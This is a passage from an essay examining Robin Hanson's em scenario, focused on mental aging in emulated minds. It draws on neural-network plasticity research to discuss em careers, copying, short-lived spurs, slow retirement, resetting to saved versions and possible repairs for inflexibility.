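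Language models lose plasticity too, but more slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

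The larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but all of them eventually got worse. The smallest model began to decline right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters began after the seventh. The amount of training before decline rose with model size to the power 0.83, so a model twice as large could train about 77% longer before declining. Extrapolating from this, a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. The effect was much smaller than the collapse in the ImageNet experiment, and differences between the training languages often hid it.

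Longer training can also make a model fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but scored up to 3% lower after both were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers saw no such decline in a model with seven billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the later extrapolation. In much smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more harm the longer a model had trained. Of all these results, this is the closest to Hanson's claim that adapted systems become fragile.

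Most earlier experiments switched abruptly between tasks, which few jobs do. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next by mixing the images, labels or training examples, and their networks lost much less plasticity. But abruptness doesn't explain all of the loss, since three of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

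Prevention can reduce performance in the short run. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that pulling weights more strongly toward zero during training made language models more adaptable. Some of these models performed worse after initial training but better after further training. Hanson's adaptable species face a similar trade-off.

These experiments show that a system can lose flexibility through learning alone, but not that brains do, or how fast. The networks learn by calculating how each weight affects the error, and neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent. There is also no way to convert training tokens into years of human experience. Brains must already have some way of staying plastic, since people learn new jobs and languages after decades of varied experience, and an em would inherit it. But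 there was no selection pressure for that mechanism to last three hundred years. This seems a better argument for eventual decline in ems than any direct comparison with ImageNet.

### Whether a tangled brain should rot faster

Hanson appears to contradict himself on whether less modular software rots faster. On Minds Almost Meeting, Callard asked about building software without modules from the start, and Hanson replied that "it just means it rots faster". Yet in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he describes the brain as densely connected, less modular than written software, and slower to rot.

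Hanson resolves this through abstraction, which means replacing many similar pieces with fewer, more general ones. A programmer with plenty of memory can write a new module without organizing it well. Evolution could not add abilities this way, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. Each new ability required growing more tissue, deleting something old or representing what was already there more efficiently. Over eons, in his view, this produced a brain that is well organized even though its parts are hard to separate.

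Both statements can then be true. In the earlier ten-module example, every adaptation adds a link. A system with good abstractions might start with more links but rarely need a new one, because its general structures already cover most new demands. It would be harder to change at first but would deteriorate more slowly.

But this mostly explains why the inherited machinery for learning lasts, while an em's working life depends on what it has learned since birth. The argument might extend to that learning, since a learner also has a limited brain and has to reuse parts of it. Lemire suspects that he uses many of the same neurons for French and English. If so, what people learn over a lifetime might be well abstracted too, and ems might last longer than Hanson expects, at least until they ran out of brain capacity.

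Hanson proposed testing this theory on code written by other programs. Such code should be even more modular than human-written code, worse organized and quicker to rot. A reader of *How Does Brain Code Differ?* confirmed that programmers rarely edit code generated from, say, a database's structure, and instead regenerate it whenever the structure changes. But regenerating it takes almost no effort, so they would probably do this even if the code aged well. In *SlopCodeBench*, programs written by AI agents eroded faster than human projects, which seems to fit the prediction better. However, those agents are trained networks, so they are arguably closer to brains than to the hand-written software Hanson had in mind.

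Others dispute that the brain is so tangled. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, claimed modularity mainly for the cortex and accepted that the lower brain is like spaghetti. Lemire notes that a stroke can leave someone blind or unable to walk without doing both. That shows that different parts of the brain do different jobs, but not that a person can revise one set of habits without disturbing others, which is the kind of modularity that matters for rot.

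Learning may not even make a brain more interconnected. Hanson has suggested elsewhere that brains start out highly connected and prune long connections as they find good paths for a task. *Changing cognitive chimera states in human brain networks with age* reports that brain regions work together more closely from adolescence into adulthood and then less closely in older adulthood, although the study did not test anyone's cognitive abilities. Hanson could answer that dependence between learned things is different from wiring or synchronized activity. For example, a lawyer's drafting habits can depend on reading habits without any extra connection that a scan would detect. His explanation would then rely on a quantity that nobody has yet measured in a brain.

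## How mental aging shapes em careers, copying and retirement

A firm that wants a thousand human plumbers has to find or train a thousand people, but in an em economy it can train one em and copy him. If the training takes ten years, each of the thousand copies has to earn back the cost of less than four days of training.

Hanson expects clans to want productivity to vary widely among trainees but little among workers. A trainee who turns out badly wastes only one em's training, while an exceptional one can be copied to make thousands of workers. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and deleting all but the best, which would start the next generation.

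### The age of peak productivity

People today are most productive at about 40 to 50, according to Hanson's *Introduction* to the book. He puts the peak for ems somewhere between 50 and a few centuries, depending on the job. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson uses artists to show how much the best age can vary. Painters who work by experiment tend to do their best work at about 46 to 52, and conceptual painters at 24 to 34.

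The artists' careers show that the peak age depends on the kind of work, but they aren't evidence for a peak at 150. A later peak makes sense if ems escape bodily decline and keep gaining useful experience. Ems should peak not long after 50 if learning causes most of the human decline, but they might keep improving for much longer if aging tissue causes most of it. Hanson's range is wide enough to cover both cases.

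Most working ems would be near the age of peak productivity because employers choose which ages to copy. Suppose a clan has saved versions of its plumber at 30, 70 and 150. They all cost the same to run, so employers will copy whichever one does the job best. Suppose that is the 70-year-old. If the clan runs 10,000 copies of him, plus one plumber at every age from 20 to 120, about 99% of its plumbers are 70.

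### How aging helps set the speed of ems

On the Future Thinkers podcast, Hanson explained why he expects ems to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. An em would like to learn a job once and do it in much the same way for a career of perhaps a century or more. By then its mind is becoming fragile, so it might as well retire. Jobs change substantially in about the time the economy takes to double, which he guesses is a month, so an em wants to run fast enough to fit its career into that month.

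To fit its career into one doubling of the economy, an em must run at a multiple of human speed equal to its career length divided by the doubling time. If the economy doubles every month, a century-long career, or 1,200 months, requires 1,200 times human speed. At Hanson's rounder figure of 1,000, most of that career fits into one doubling. The em's skills then become outdated at about the same time as its mind loses flexibility, so few ems have to retrain. An em at only 100 times human speed would live through 12 doublings during a century-long career and would have to keep learning new ways of working.

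Kilo-ems would have calmer working lives than people have now. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so a 45-year human career spans three doublings, while a kilo-em's subjective century spans 1.2 doublings of the em economy. Hanson also expects somewhat less innovation per doubling in the em economy, because more of its growth comes from making more ems and machines.

Running even faster would not raise the hardware cost of an hour's work, since a faster em also finishes sooner, but it would limit how far away an em's colleagues could be. A human reacts in about a tenth of a second, and a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster, reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so a signal can reach a colleague 15 kilometers away and return without a noticeable delay. At 10,000 times human speed, the colleague would have to be within 1.5 kilometers, and most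 of the city would be too far away for a natural conversation.

Hanson derives em speed from career length, but on The Jim Rutt Show he derived career length from speed, so one of the two figures needs separate evidence. If minds stayed flexible for 300 years, ems would have to run at 3,600 times human speed to avoid retraining, and their colleagues would have to be within about four kilometers. If minds became inflexible after 20 years, 240 times human speed would be enough.

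### What copying does and does not reset

A copy has the same mental age as its original, so copying the plumber at 150 produces another plumber with 150 years of habits. A clan that wants a more flexible worker has to use an earlier saved version, a younger em, or a new scan of a young human. The saved version already knows how to live and work as an em, at least as of the day it was saved, while a newly scanned human has to learn this.

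Hanson guessed on Overcoming Bias that copies of fresh scans of young humans would replace aged ems. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain. He also expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and younger people to follow because they learn better. He said on Future Thinkers that em firms might even ask parents for permission to scan a promising child destructively.

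Copying doesn't make an em younger, but it gets far more work out of each day of aging. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk (Hanson, 2012), describes a plumber who splits into 1,000 copies each morning, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. The clan gets 2,000 hours of work, about what a full-time human does in a year, while the surviving plumber ages by one day.

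Hanson used the example to show that an em can remember a leisurely life while its copies spend most of their time working. He connected this to aging on Future Thinkers while discussing spurs, the short-lived copies that do a task and then end or retire. He said that an em that uses spurs learns less from the day's work but also "doesn't get older and more fragile" from it.

The plumber loses what his copies learned in the other 1,998 hours because, Hanson assumes, early ems cannot merge their memories. A spur can write a report before it ends, or the clan can archive it and wake it later to answer questions, but neither gives the plumber the spur's practice. He still does two hours of plumbing a day, which comes to 73,000 hours over a century, or about 36 years of full-time human work. It is unclear how much his free time ages him. If inflexibility comes mainly from adapting to a job, a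 century of short working days might leave him more flexible than a century of long ones.

Spurs also cut costs by a factor of two or three. An em that works 8 to 12 hours needs the rest of the day to recover, whereas a spur can start rested and stop before it needs to recover. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy. Most ems at any moment would therefore end or retire within hours, and only the minority that continue from day to day would have careers long enough for mental aging to cut short.

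### Ending and slow retirement

When the continuing plumber can no longer compete, he can end or retire to a slower speed. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a few hours they chose not to remember. Ending after a century is a bigger loss because no younger copy has the memories of the last decades, though an archived copy would preserve them.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson suggested that ems retire at a thousandth of their working speed. Because cost is proportional to speed, a retiree needs a thousandth as much money per calendar year. A year of experience costs the same as before but takes a thousand times as long, so the retiree's savings have time to earn the money for it.

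In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it costs 10 cents a year, which its savings can earn at 1% interest. The em can live on the interest indefinitely, although it experiences only about a week every 20 years.

Returns in Hanson's economy could be much higher. Suppose the plumber is a kilo-em, his savings double every month along with the economy, and hardware prices stay the same. To retire permanently at full speed, he would need to save about 120 subjective years of living costs. To retire at a thousandth of that speed, he would need only about six weeks of those full-speed costs.

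Slow retirement has its own danger, because a retiree experiences very little before the world changes. A kilo-em who slows down a thousandfold runs at human speed, so if the em era lasts two calendar years, he gets two years of retirement before something unknown replaces that era. Hanson told Klein that em retirees "will care greatly" about what comes next. On Econlib, Bryan Caplan thought the book's passage promising a "comfortable indefinite retirement" greatly overstated the quality of em life.

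Retirement could also separate friends, since an em at human speed cannot hold a normal conversation with one running a thousand times faster. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand ems, including friends and partners, and have them end or retire together. He expects this mainly in jobs that need many identical teams. Shared retirement dates would waste some ability, because minds decline at different rates and the most flexible members would have to stop with the rest. But the employer could replace the whole team with a younger saved version.

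### Rerunning a worker saved at the peak

An employer that has saved an em at its best may never need an older copy. Shulman proposed saving ems regularly, finding the state in which they were most productive, and starting a new copy from it for every short task. Alexander describes a hospital that saves a surgeon after a good night's sleep, runs a copy until it gets tired, and then starts again from the rested version, forever. The blog Cold Takes likewise says that digital people "need not die or age". Hanson himself accepts some resetting, since he expects employers to return depressed or lovesick ems to versions saved before the trouble began.

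A saved worker learns nothing while the world changes. Hanson recommends measuring change in economic doublings, and by that measure a month in the em economy is like 15 years today. Restarting a plumber saved a month ago would be like rehiring someone after 15 years away from the trade. After a year, the gap would be like 180 years. Running him faster doesn't help, because his knowledge goes out of date in calendar time.

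Even so, an employer with a single machine running at 1,000 times human speed could get 730,000 one-hour jobs done in a month, one after another, starting each from a saved copy of a plumber in peak condition.

The clan can then update the saved version. Shulman allowed for this by suggesting new snapshots after an em has learned what a job requires. Each update adds experience, so the saved plumber ages, but only while he is retraining. If catching up with each doubling takes him a subjective year, he ages 24 years over an era of two calendar years, from 70 to 94, and may never become too inflexible. If it takes ten years, he ages 240 years, and the clan will probably need a younger mind before the era ends.

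In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to Shulman that relying on brief copies of a single em could greatly reduce innovation. Ems that do different tasks adapt in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to combine in one mind. The em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. This matters most in jobs where today's work depends on yesterday's, such as managing people or developing a complicated design. The problem doesn't arise for Alexander's surgeon because Alexander assumes that nothing carries over from one day to the next.

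Resetting therefore means that aging barely affects the supply of short, routine work. It helps much less with jobs that need one continuous memory, where Hanson's limit on careers could still apply. Even in those jobs, when an em becomes too inflexible to continue, the economy may lose little and the em that has to retire may bear most of the loss, because a clan can train one successor and copy it wherever the same experience is useful.

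### Repairing old minds

Engineers might also find small changes that keep old ems flexible. Hanson's scenario already allows for small tweaks, such as making an em more focused or optimistic, and he said on Future Thinkers that engineers would find them by trial and error.

Hanson allows for tweaks that could as much as double an em's IQ, according to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor. The reviewer finds Hanson's reasons for expecting little effect on the scenario "somewhat plausible" but thinks they will convince few skeptics. It would be surprising if small changes could raise intelligence that much and none of them slowed mental aging.

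Ems would also be unusually good subjects for research on aging. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review points out that a laboratory could run randomized trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died. Shulman expected most alterations to do harm but some to increase productivity. Engineers could test a treatment for inflexibility by making 2,000 copies of a plumber archived at age 150, treating half of them, and teaching them all a new trade. A subjective year of lessons would take kilo-ems about nine hours. Checking for side effects over a subjective century would take less than an hour at a million times human speed.

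Hanson doubts that speed and numbers help as much as this suggests. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post about AI research, he argued that progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would make only about ten times as much progress. His comparison of the brain to tangled code is a better argument against redesigning a mind than against finding a useful tweak. Finding a tweak may not require much understanding, and continual backpropagation is an example of this in artificial networks.

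Hanson guessed on Overcoming Bias that the ability to redesign brains substantially could end the em era. If redesign requires systems that don't rot, and those are hard to make, the era might last longer. But a treatment that only doubled an em's useful career would not have to stop rot completely. It would produce something like the variation with older peak ages that the book already considers. Even so, a plumber with 200 good years at 1,000 times human speed would live through 2.4 doublings of the economy. He would have to retrain along the way or run at 2,400 times human speed, with his colleagues within about six kilometers.
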